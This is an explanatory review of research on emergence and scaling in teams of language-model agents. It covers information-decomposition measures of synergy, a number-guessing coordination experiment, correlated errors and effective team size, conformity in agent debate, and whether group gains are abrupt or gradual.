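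Mutual information does not distinguish between sources that give the same information and sources that must be combined to give it. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate this with two pairs of letters. In the first pair, one letter contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, so neither is useful alone. In the second pair, both letters contain the same unencrypted message. Both pairs convey the whole message, so their total information is the same.

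Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate the two cases, called partial information decomposition. It divides what two agents, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, reveal about an outcome *Y* into four parts:

*I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*) = *U*<sub>1</sub> + *U*<sub>2</sub> + *R* + *S*

*U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> are the unique information that only one agent carries, *R* is the redundancy that both carry, and *S* is the synergy. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person's two eyes. Information about colour is redundant because it remains when either eye closes, whereas stereoscopic depth is synergistic because it requires both eyes. Each agent alone reveals its unique part plus the redundant part, so *I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *Y*) = *U*<sub>1</sub> +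 *R* and *I*(*X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*) = *U*<sub>2</sub> + *R*.

In the exclusive-or case, which gives pure synergy, each agent holds a random bit, and the outcome is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. In the copies case, which gives pure redundancy, the outcome is a random bit and both agents hold a copy of it.

| Information about the outcome, in bits | Exclusive-or | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
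| From agent 1 alone | 0 | 1 |
| From agent 2 alone | 0 | 1 |
| From both together | 1 | 1 |
| Unique to either agent | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic | 1 | 0 |

In the exclusive-or case, an agent that holds a 1 cannot tell whether the other bit matches, so for each agent, unique and redundant information must add up to zero. If no part can be negative, both are zero, and the one bit that the pair reveals must be synergy. In the copies case, agent 1 already reveals the whole bit, which leaves nothing for agent 2's unique part or for synergy. Agent 2 also reveals the whole bit, so agent 1's unique part is zero too, and the whole bit is redundant.

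Most cases have four unknowns but only three equations, so researchers need an extra rule, usually a formula for redundancy. One common choice, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the information the less informative agent provides alone.

### Causal emergence

Researchers study how a group behaves over time by using its present state to predict its future. This approach grew out of work on causal emergence, the idea that a large-scale description of a system can capture cause and effect better than a detailed one. The idea resembles Krakauer and colleagues' coarse-graining. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates causal emergence with a gas, whose pressure and temperature follow exact equations although its molecules collide at random.

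The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and co-authors published the first version of the theory in 2013. As Hoel (2026) recounts in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, it relies on a quantity called effective information. An experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and calculates how much the starting state reveals about the next one. Suppose a system has four states. A, B and C each lead at random to A, B or C, and D always leads back to D. The effective information is 0.81 bits. If the experimenter treats A, B and C as a single state, each of the two resulting states leads only to itself. The effective information rises to 1 bit, which means the less detailed description links cause and effect more tightly.

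Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, point out that this gain depends on weighting the states equally at each scale. If the states keep their natural frequencies, a summary can never carry more information about the future than the full description, by the same theorem that Tran and Kiela applied to agents' messages. Rosas and colleagues also object that equal weighting may count transitions the system never makes, and that the method requires exact knowledge of how every detailed state leads to the next. Hoel accepts that critics have questioned the equal weighting and that the 2013 theory picks out only one scale. The revised theory adds up the gains across a series of scales but still weights the states equally. Nobody could list every state of a group of language-model agents, let alone try each one, because the states include thousands of words of text.

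Rosas and colleagues developed a rival theory that compares a macro variable, a quantity that describes the whole group, with the group's individual members. The macro variable is causally emergent if it predicts something about the group's future that no single member predicts. Researchers can test this on ordinary records of behaviour, but "causal" then means only that one thing helps to predict another. Mediano and colleagues add that the same formulas can support claims about real causes if the data come from suitable interventions.

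### Three tests of emergence over time

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe three tests based on this theory.

**Pairwise synergy** uses two agents' current states as the sources and their joint next state as the outcome. The researcher calculates it for every pair and takes the median. This method requires no macro variable, but it misses any synergy that appears only among three or more agents.

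**The unique-information criterion** is met when the macro variable *V* carries information about the agents' next states that no single agent's current state carries. It follows the theory most closely, but requires detailed statistics on how all the agents behave together, which are rarely available.

**The practical criterion** compares how well the macro variable predicts its own future with the sum of what each of *n* agents reveals about that future:

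Ψ = *I*(*V*<sub>now</sub>; *V*<sub>next</sub>) − [*I*(*X*<sub>1,now</sub>; *V*<sub>next</sub>) + … + *I*(*X*<sub>*n*,now</sub>; *V*<sub>next</sub>)]

Under the theory's assumptions, a positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence. Ψ is easy to calculate because each term involves only two quantities, and it needs no formula for redundancy.

A negative Ψ is inconclusive. Suppose ten identical agents all hold the same bit, which serves as the macro variable and never changes during a run. The macro variable and each agent all provide 1 bit of information about the macro variable's future, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. The true synergy is zero, but Ψ is negative because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times. This repeated subtraction can hide real synergy. If each agent also holds a private bit, and the macro variable includes whether the number of private bits equal to 1 is odd or even, the group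 has one bit of synergy, but Ψ rises only to −8.

*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects the score by adding back *n* − 1 times the information that all the members share. For the ten identical agents, this gives −9 + 9 = 0, as it should. The paper also applies the correction to six schools of ten fish, using the school's centre as the macro variable. The average score rose from −0.01 to 0.98, so almost all of the new score comes from the correction, which is about 0.11 of shared information multiplied by nine.

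The correction also requires a formula for redundancy, which the practical criterion was designed to avoid. Sas and colleagues used minimum mutual information, which Riedl and Rosas describe as an upper bound, so the correction may add back too much. In simulated flocks, the ranking changed when the measure also corrected for information shared within smaller subgroups. A rigid flock that circled together scored higher than the livelier flock that had ranked first on the uncorrected measure. Sas and colleagues want to see more simulations before drawing a firm conclusion.

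A positive score can occur without any interaction. Suppose two agents each draw a random bit at the start of a run and keep it, without communicating. Let the macro variable be whether the two bits match. Over many runs, this variable predicts its own future perfectly, while neither agent's bit alone predicts it at all, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Rosas and colleagues give a similar example and note that its elements do not interact. Their theory describes how information is spread across a system, not whether the parts affect one another. To support a claim about interaction, researchers need to compare a positive score with the score of agents that cannot influence each other, as in Kim and colleagues' independent topology.

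### Ten agents guess a number

Riedl (2025) applied these ideas to teams of language-model agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. In the main experiment, ten agents running GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents received only the message "too high" or "too low". They could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many agents were playing.

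The game is hard because agents that reason alike change their guesses in the same way. If the target is 84 and all ten agents guess 8, the total is 80, which is too low. If they all then guess 9, the total is 90, which is too high. The group can succeed only if some agents guess higher than others. In pilot runs with groups of 3 to 15 agents, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

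A single agent guessing the total alone could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The difficulty comes entirely from dividing the guess among agents that cannot talk to each other. Riedl states that the study does not test whether a team beats one agent, so it provides no evidence of a group capability in that sense.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the plain condition received the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who enjoys classical music. In the theory-of-mind condition, agents also had characters and were told to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement them.

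Riedl recorded how far each guess was from an equal share of the target and sorted these differences into high and low. The macro variable was the group's total error. Riedl applied the pairwise test and the practical criterion, but not the unique-information criterion. Riedl also tested how well three agents jointly predict the group's next error.

Riedl also compared the results with shuffled versions of the same data. One control swapped guesses among agents within each round, which kept the group's total the same but destroyed any stable roles, such as one agent always guessing low. Another disrupted the timing across rounds, to test whether the agents were adjusting to one another over time. A score from the real data counts as evidence of coordination only if it exceeds the scores from the shuffled data. In the table, *p* is the probability of a result at least this strong if there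 were no effect.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above shuffled data | *p* = 1.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | *p* = 6.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | *p* = 0.02 |
| Three agents predict the next group error | *p* = 0.97 | *p* = 0.85 | *p* = 3.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |

The success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions, but with the theory-of-mind instruction, the agents settled into more distinct roles and the group's error became more predictable. A third agent added almost no information beyond what the best pair provided, so the predictability came mainly from alignment between agents. Riedl describes these groups as integrated collectives, yet they showed pairwise synergy less often than the other groups did.

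The evidence from the practical criterion is also weaker than its tiny *p*-values suggest. Only about 3.5% of groups passed it individually at the usual 5% threshold, fewer than expected by chance. The result is significant only when Riedl pools the groups. With steady trends over time removed, the median group scored 0.07 above its shuffled versions, on a macro variable that carries about one bit. This suggests a slight tendency across hundreds of groups but does not identify any particular group as emergent.

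The pairwise results depend on the control. In one check, Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two. With steady trends removed, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not (*p* = 0.99). When Riedl instead subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that only halve the range, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy (*p* = 0.025). Riedl prefers this comparison because it removes the effect of agents following the feedback independently. That is reasonable, but the evidence for synergy between agents then comes from only one condition, with a modest *p*-value.

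Riedl then asked whether synergy helps groups succeed. Groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns, so Riedl measured synergy and redundancy only over the first ten rounds. About 23% of groups had finished before then, and Riedl reweighted the remaining groups to compensate. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (0.24, *p* = 0.014). The more redundancy a group had, the more strongly its synergy was associated with success, and vice versa.

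A plausible explanation is that agents need enough in common to pursue the same total and enough difference to avoid overshooting it together. However, the finding is a correlation from one game and one model, in a study with many other analyses. Riedl also estimated how much the theory-of-mind instruction improved success by increasing synergy, but the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.053).

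### Should claims of emergence depend on synergy?

AI researchers use "synergy" for interactions between parts of one neural network, for gains from combining agents, and for improvements when people work with AI. Without a shared definition, nobody can compare claims of synergy or show that one is wrong. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about a relevant outcome. A researcher could then refute a claim of emergence by showing that the synergy is zero.

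The proposal also helps explain why a team needs some differences between its members to have synergy, since identical agents can supply only redundancy. Redundancy makes a group robust because another agent can replace one that fails, whereas synergy is fragile. In the exclusive-or case, losing either bit destroys all the information about the outcome.

According to Riedl and Rosas, researchers do not always need to calculate every part, because ruling out the alternatives is sometimes enough. In a study of people working with an AI system, users improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. The AI's unique information about those answers was therefore close to zero, so the improvement had to come from another source.

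One objection is that researchers disagree on how to calculate redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, and no single formula can satisfy all the principles behind them. Suppose one agent extracts the figures for a financial report and another does the calculations. The report passes review only if both are right, and each is right half the time, independently. The two agents' results together carry 0.81 bits about whether the report passes. Minimum mutual information gives 0.50 bits of synergy, while a method that Riedl and Rosas work through in their appendix gives 0.31 bits for the same rule. They reply that many of the formulas agree in practical cases and that researchers should check more than one.

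The disagreement matters most for the pairwise test. If two agents hold independent random bits and the outcome is the pair of bits, Williams and Beer's original formula gives one bit of redundancy, even though the agents have nothing in common. The equations then imply one bit of synergy as well. The outcome in the pairwise test is the two agents' joint next state, so the test has this same structure if each agent just repeats its own behaviour. Riedl's main analysis used Williams and Beer's formula, so its controls have to remove this false synergy. The main text describes a timing control that keeps each agent's own pattern intact, which would remove it. The appendix describes reordering short blocks of rounds for all agents at once, which also breaks up each agent's own habits and might leave some false synergy.

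The full decomposition quickly becomes impractical to calculate as a group grows. It has four parts for two agents, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five, and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas regard it as intractable from about six agents. Researchers can instead study pairs or triplets, or use a summary such as Ψ, but pairs miss patterns that involve more agents, and Ψ mixes synergy with redundancy.

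The result also depends on what the researcher chooses to measure and how they define a part. For the two agents that keep their random bits, Ψ is 1 if the macro variable is whether the bits match, but 0 if it is the first agent's bit. Converting a solver and a verifier into one agent with two skills, as Li does, would turn any synergy between them into information held by a single agent. Mediano and colleagues defend this dependence, arguing that a theory about wholes and parts should give a different result when the parts change. Riedl and Rosas also accept that researchers must choose the parts, the outcome and the time step themselves, and ask them to justify their choices and try alternatives. Doing so makes claims easier to check, but two careful researchers could still reach opposite conclusions about the same team.

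Short records add to the problem, because chance patterns look like information. With guesses sorted into high and low, two agents have four possible joint states now and four in the next round, which makes sixteen combinations. If a run supplies only 15 steps, then by a standard approximation two agents behaving at random would appear to carry roughly 0.4 bits about their next state. Some of this can show up as synergy. In Ψ, the same error lowers the raw score, since the formula subtracts ten inflated terms and adds only one. Riedl smoothed the estimates and subtracted the values typical of shuffled data, but the result then depends on how well the shuffling was done.

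Even an accurate measurement of synergy would not establish that a group has a capability. When Riedl repeated the game with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, groups succeeded only 5.5% to 14% of the time, yet the pooled pairwise test was still highly significant. Conversely, if a team always succeeds, its success is certain regardless of what the agents' behaviour reveals, so synergy about success is zero. A perfectly reliable group capability would therefore fail the proposed criterion unless the researcher chose an outcome that still varied.

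Riedl and Rosas also count a gain as synergy when an AI system only prompts a person to use knowledge they already had, because that knowledge did not appear in the answers the person gave when working alone. By that reasoning, an agent that told another to think step by step would create synergy, even though a user could put the same instruction in a single agent's prompt.

To find out what causes synergy, Riedl and Rosas recommend changing something at random, such as a role or a prompt, and measuring again. This is much easier with software agents than with people or fish. A researcher can rerun a team on the same task with its messages blocked or replaced with messages from an unrelated run. If synergy and success both fall, the content of the messages mattered. If only synergy falls, the team did not need that synergy to do the task.

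## Correlated errors and why adding agents stops helping

A vote among thirty agents that tend to make the same mistakes provides much less evidence than a vote among thirty agents whose mistakes are unrelated. The number of agents determines what a team costs to run but is a poor guide to how much the extra members contribute. A better measure is the effective team size, the number of independent agents that would provide as much evidence as the actual team.

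### Effective team size

Survey statisticians have long dealt with the same problem. A pollster who interviews five people in one household learns less than one who interviews five strangers, because people who live together tend to hold similar views. The standard correction goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish (1965):

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

A team of *N* agents is equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent agents, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them, for example in whether they answer correctly. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *N* independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by *N*, but correlation makes the result 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ times as large. The effective size is therefore *N* when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. For values in between, it stays below 1/ρ, so a team with a correlation of 0.5 is always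 equivalent to fewer than two independent agents.

Panels of different models also score low on this measure. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that looked for cryptographic software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluators.

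*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak members of a team with stronger ones may therefore make its remaining mistakes more alike.

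Agents can be correlated without communicating. The agent in the earlier example that always solves the same one task in ten has a correlation of 1 with a copy of itself, although neither has influenced the other. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) points out that when copies of one model answer separately, ρ measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. A small effective team size is therefore not evidence that the agents conformed to one another.

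### The Ringelmann scaling law

Kish's formula describes a team of a given size. To predict what happens as a team grows, we also need to know how the correlation changes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers (Bertalanič and Fortuna, June 2026), proposes the simple model ρ = *cN*<sup>−β</sup>. The constant *c* sets the level of correlation, and β sets how quickly it falls as the team grows. The value of β puts a team in one of three regimes. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to example values.

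| Regime | Effective size of a large team | Example | 30 agents | 300 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling (β = 0) | Approaches 1/*c* | *c* = 0.57 | 1.7 | 1.75 |
| Sublinear (β between 0 and 1) | Grows like *N*<sup>β</sup>/*c* | *c* = 0.33, β = 0.25 | 5.9 | 12 |
| Linear (β of 1 or more) | Grows in proportion to *N* | *c* = 0.33, β = 1 | 23 | 226 |

In the first example, ρ stays at 0.57 whatever the team's size, so thirty agents are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.57), or about 1.7, independent agents. In the second, 30<sup>0.25</sup> is 2.34, so ρ falls to 0.33 / 2.34 = 0.14, and the team is equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.14), or about 6, independent agents. No team that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested reached the linear regime.

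The law takes its name from Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard as the group grows. Later psychologists attributed the loss to poor coordination and to people making less effort in a group. When Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted Kish's formula to Ringelmann's data for groups of up to eight, they got a ρ of 0.12, compared with 0.56 to 0.85 for debating language models. In a group of eight, a ρ of 0.12 means each person contributes 54% of what they would alone, and a ρ of 0.85 means each agent contributes 14%. They claim only that the curves have a similar shape, not that language models make less effort in groups. The rope curve also measures force, while the language model curve measures the evidence that the agents' votes provide.

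### Debate, reconsideration and irrelevant text

Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted their law to 44 combinations of model, task and condition, with teams of up to 30 agents. Most agents used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The three tasks were MMLU-Hard (hard multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (hard multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science) and GSM-Hard (school mathematics problems with large numbers).

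Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice, and the most common final answer became the team's answer. In the debate condition, agents saw their teammates' answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer, formatted as if a teammate had written it. In the placebo condition, agents saw text of similar length that other agents had written about different questions.

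The table shows results for teams of thirty agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Effective size here measures the variety of the team's final answers.

| Task | Accuracy of one agent | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after self-correction | Effective size: debate | Effective size: self-correction | Effective size: irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5% | 57.9% | 58.7% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
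| GSM-Hard | 10.0% | 26.4% | 28.2% | 1.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.3% | 31.8% | 31.3% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Self-correction raised accuracy on GSM-Hard by 18 percentage points with no information from other agents, and debate did no better. The two conditions were within two points on every task, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate also used roughly ten times as many prompt tokens, because every agent read 29 messages.

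On GSM-Hard, irrelevant text and self-correction also left teams with almost the same variety of answers. This is likely because the prompt showed every agent its own previous answer in all three conditions, so an agent that received irrelevant messages could still check its own work. On the multiple-choice tasks, however, irrelevant text produced more varied answers than self-correction did.

A second look probably helped so much because the prompt told agents to answer first and give their reasoning afterwards, so the first answer was close to a snap judgement. Fortuna and Bertalanič used the same format with 13 open models. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, revision raised accuracy by 26.5 points when agents had one peer and by 26.6 when they had 29. Two of the models reason before answering regardless of the prompt. Across five benchmarks, these two gained 3.2 and 6.7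 points, while the others gained about 12 on average, although the two also started with higher scores and had less room to improve. Much of the gain that people credit to debate therefore seems to come from letting a model think again.

The effective size of about six on GSM-Hard also overstates the benefit of adding agents, because it counts different answers and most of the answers were wrong. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the correlation in whether agents were right, they found a hard limit on effective size in every condition. Thirty agents were then equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones after self-correction and 1.1 after debate.

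### Conformity between agents

Agents in the debates learned from one another. With ten agents on GSM-Hard, an agent with a wrong answer adopted a correct majority's answer 79% of the time, while an agent with a correct answer switched to a wrong majority's answer 24% of the time. On MMLU-Hard the figures were 89% and 60%. Individual agents therefore improved on balance, but their answers also became more alike. After debate on GPQA Diamond, all thirty agents agreed on a wrong answer for 48% of the questions, which no voting rule could correct. The figure was 35% after self-correction and 11% after irrelevant text.

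Bertalanič and Fortuna also offer an explanation of why conformity produces a hard ceiling. Suppose an agent outside the majority reads the answers of *k* peers in each round, and each majority peer it reads has a probability α of winning it over. Once most agents agree, the remaining disagreement *d* shrinks like this over τ rounds:

*d*<sub>τ</sub> ≈ *d*<sub>0</sub>(1 − α)<sup>*k*τ</sup>

Under this approximation, only the product of peers and rounds matters, so reading two peers for three rounds should have the same effect as reading one peer for six. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, these two schedules produced similar agreement, between 0.56 and 0.61. If α, *k* and the initial disagreement do not depend on team size, neither does the final correlation, so β is 0. The approximation was less accurate on questions where agents disagreed widely at the start.

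Conformity only partly explains the ceiling. On MMLU-Hard, copies of Qwen2.5-7B had an agreement score of about 0.97 before they exchanged any messages.

### Predicting thirty agents from five

A developer would like to know whether a large team is worthwhile before paying for it. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted *c* and β to teams of two, three and five agents, then predicted the effective size of teams of seven to thirty. The average error was 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.8% for Ministral-8B and 11.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. For thirty Qwen agents debating on GSM-Hard, the predicted effective size was 1.72 and the measured size was 1.79.

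The law did far better than two rival curves, whose errors ranged from 31% to 73%. But each rival had three adjustable parameters fitted to only three team sizes, which makes large extrapolation errors likely. Kish's formula with a constant ρ is a fairer comparison. Its errors were 8.3%, 6.6% and 14.1% for the same three models, so β improved the predictions only slightly on average. β helped most where the correlation fell as teams grew.

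### Mixing model families

Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that, of the changes they tested, only using different models raises the ceiling. When they mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents in equal numbers, the fitted ceiling on MMLU-Hard rose from 1.2 to 1.9, but the effective size they measured with thirty agents rose only from 1.12 to 1.34. The law was much less accurate for mixed teams, with an average error of 27% when extrapolating from small teams to large ones.

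More variety does not guarantee better answers either. The mixed team scored 44.5% on MMLU-Hard, while the all-Qwen team scored 57.9% on a larger set of questions. The best five-model combination Fortuna and Bertalanič found scored 83.2% by majority vote, but its strongest member, gpt-oss-20b, scored 86.8% alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

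On 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right, which the paper takes as a sign that the group collectively "knows" the answers. This inference is weak because, on questions with four options, at least one of fifteen independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

Mixing models works better for numerical estimates than for votes, because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave agents order-of-magnitude estimation problems and averaged their estimates on a logarithmic scale. When all the agents ran the same model, about 87% of the squared error came from a bias that the copies shared, so adding more copies could remove at most the other 13% or so. A team of five different small models had an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for its best member.

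### Teams that peak early and networks of a thousand agents

Other studies have found differently shaped curves. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) report an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with the first few agents and then falls. They tested teams of one to eight agents running the same model. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far, and the first agent then wrote the final answer. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy often peaked at around four agents. With models of 7 or 8 billion, accuracy only fell as agents were added.

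Larger teams produce more text, which could itself make a conversation harder to follow, so Li and colleagues added neutral filler to give every team the same amount. Qwen2.5-72B's score on abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. Li and colleagues conclude that coordination overhead causes the decline, rather than the length of the text.

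However, the evidence for a general inverted-U law is thin. Li and colleagues used 17 questions per subject and ran each test three times, so the peak of 72.6% is 37 correct answers out of 51, compared with 33 for eight agents. They also claim the pattern only for systems in which at least two team sizes match or beat a single agent, which leaves out cases of steady decline. There were exceptions even among the larger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, which got worse in philosophy and then partly recovered as the team grew.

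The most optimistic result comes from an earlier paper. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reported that quality follows a logistic curve as networks grow to more than a thousand agents, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. An "actor" at each point of the network revised a piece of work, such as a program or a text, and a "critic" on each link told the next actor what to improve. The largest networks had 64 actors. Linking every actor to every other adds 2,016 critics, one per link, which brings the total above a thousand. All the agents ran GPT-3.5, and most networks stopped improving at about a hundred agents.

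When Qian and colleagues gave majority voting the same number of model calls, it gained only 0.9% and levelled off at about eight agents. This suggests that repeated revision can use computation that voting wastes. It does not show that the revisers must be separate agents, since one agent could revise its own work just as many times. The products also became about 7.5 times longer as networks grew from one actor to sixteen, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scores favour length. They based the logistic shape on a curve with four adjustable parameters, fitted to results from seven network sizes.

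These curves differ largely because "adding an agent" means something different in each study. In a vote, another copy of the same model adds another sample of answers the team already has, so accuracy levels off. In Li and colleagues' conversations, a new agent adds text that every later speaker must read and that may contain a mistake, so accuracy can fall. In Qian and colleagues' networks, a new agent adds another round of revision, which helps until there is little left to fix. Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates combine voting with conversation. In the follow-up, accuracy after debate peaked at an intermediate team size on most tasks, then fell by about one point or less as teams approached thirty agents.

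### Why dividing the work is different

Effective team size applies when all the agents answer the same question. Shared errors matter less when each agent does a different part of a job. Suppose five copies of a model each check a different set of accounts, and each copy gets its set right 90% of the time. The team gets 4.5 sets right on average, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the job succeeds only when all five sets are right, correlation helps, because five independent agents would all succeed 59% of the time and five perfectly correlated agents would all succeed 90% of the time.

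One agent given five times as long could also check all five sets, so dividing the work does not by itself create a group capability. But dividing the work can let a team get more done even when adding more votes no longer helps. Kim and colleagues' tests on agentic tasks fit this, since teams gained most on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts.

Agents that act in an environment can also gather new evidence, whereas agents debating a fixed question can only share what they already have. In Park and colleagues' puzzle games, an agent could try an untested move and record the result in the shared log. Another copy of the same model can then be useful if it does something different from the others.

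Bertalanič and Fortuna deliberately left out tools, specialised roles and long projects. They tested only question answering and a small programming pilot, and ran the strongest model in their study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only as a single agent. Their law predicts that teams of very accurate models will have an effective size close to one. But by their main measure, a team whose members all answer correctly also has an effective size of one, so a low value does not necessarily mean the team has failed.

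The follow-up sorts tasks by the psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1972 classification. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested tasks in which one right answer is enough and tasks in which the team averages its members' estimates. They did not test tasks in which contributions add up or tasks in which every part must succeed, which they left for later work.

Teams that divide work face a different limit, because their members have to make compatible decisions. *AgentsNet* (2025) tested this with networks of agents that had to pass messages to solve problems such as electing a single leader. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, performance fell steadily as networks grew from 20 to 100 agents, and at 100 it was close to zero on every task.

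## Sudden transitions or gradual gains

Most of the growth curves described so far are gradual. People who worry about emergence are often thinking of something more dramatic, such as a group that shows nothing unusual with ten agents but gains a new ability with a hundred. Such a claim raises three separate questions: whether the change is abrupt, whether it is a change in kind rather than degree, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

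A change can be abrupt, predictable or new in kind, in any combination. Water freezes abruptly, at a known temperature, and becomes a different kind of matter. A heated iron magnet loses its magnetism continuously as it approaches about 770°C, and above that temperature it has none of its own, which is also a change in kind. Physicists call both changes phase transitions. Buying a second server doubles a company's capacity abruptly and predictably, but produces nothing new in kind.

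### The dispute over single models

The argument about sudden gains began with single models. Wei and colleagues reported tasks on which accuracy stayed near zero across several model sizes and then rose steeply, which earlier trends had not predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring creates such jumps because it gives no credit for partial progress. According to Krakauer and colleagues' summary of the reply, some of the abrupt improvements became continuous under a more continuous measure of success.

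For example, if a job has ten independent steps that must all succeed, the chance of finishing it is the reliability of one step raised to the tenth power.

| Reliability of each step | Steps right, on average | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A modest increase in the number of correct steps, from 8 to 9.9, takes the system from rarely finishing a job to finishing jobs reliably.

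The same arithmetic may explain much of the jump in three-digit addition. If an answer has three digits, each equally hard and independent of the others, the three models' scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole sums correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. On a logarithmic scale of model size, the share of correct sums rises about three times as fast between the two larger models as between the two smaller ones, while the share of correct digits rises somewhat more slowly. Three model sizes are also too few to show whether or where a jump occurs, since the largest is thirteen times the size of the next.

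All-or-nothing scoring, shown in the last column of the table, is useful to a customer who needs all ten steps. But it is a mistake to infer from that column that something inside the system changed suddenly. The same mistake is easy to make with teams. If ten agents each carry out one step, and better models raise each agent's reliability from 90% to 99%, the team's success rate rises from 35% to 90% with no change in how the agents interact.

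According to Krakauer and colleagues, later studies questioned whether continuous measures generally smooth out the jumps in performance. Another explanation is that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and that training them to follow instructions adds to the effect. A seemingly new ability would then be a by-product of this gradual improvement.

Krakauer and colleagues look for evidence inside the network instead. They dismiss the well-known pattern in which a model's test error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows, because ordinary statistical regression can show the same pattern. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In that work, the peak in the error coincided with a change in how the network encoded what it had learned. Such a change in encoding is evidence of a qualitative change, whether the test scores are smooth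 or jagged.

### Thresholds in a majority vote

Groups can also produce steep curves for reasons unrelated to partial credit. Suppose independent agents each answer a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Each agent's accuracy | 11 agents | 101 agents | 1,001 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 2% | Below 0.1% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |
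| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Above 99.9% |

With 101 agents that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Near 50%, each extra percentage point of individual accuracy adds about eight points to the group's accuracy. The curve is still smooth. It gets steeper around the same 50% threshold as the group grows, but it would become a true step only in an infinitely large group.

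The threshold comes from combining many votes, not from the scoring, which is the same for one agent and for the group. Under the definitions used here, this is not an emergent capability, because the voters never influence one another and the result comes from more attempts plus a counting rule. The result also depends on the agents answering independently. If all 101 agents share a single answer half the time and answer independently the other half, a group whose members are each right 60% of the time is right only 79% of the time.

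### Fifty agents and two meaningless options

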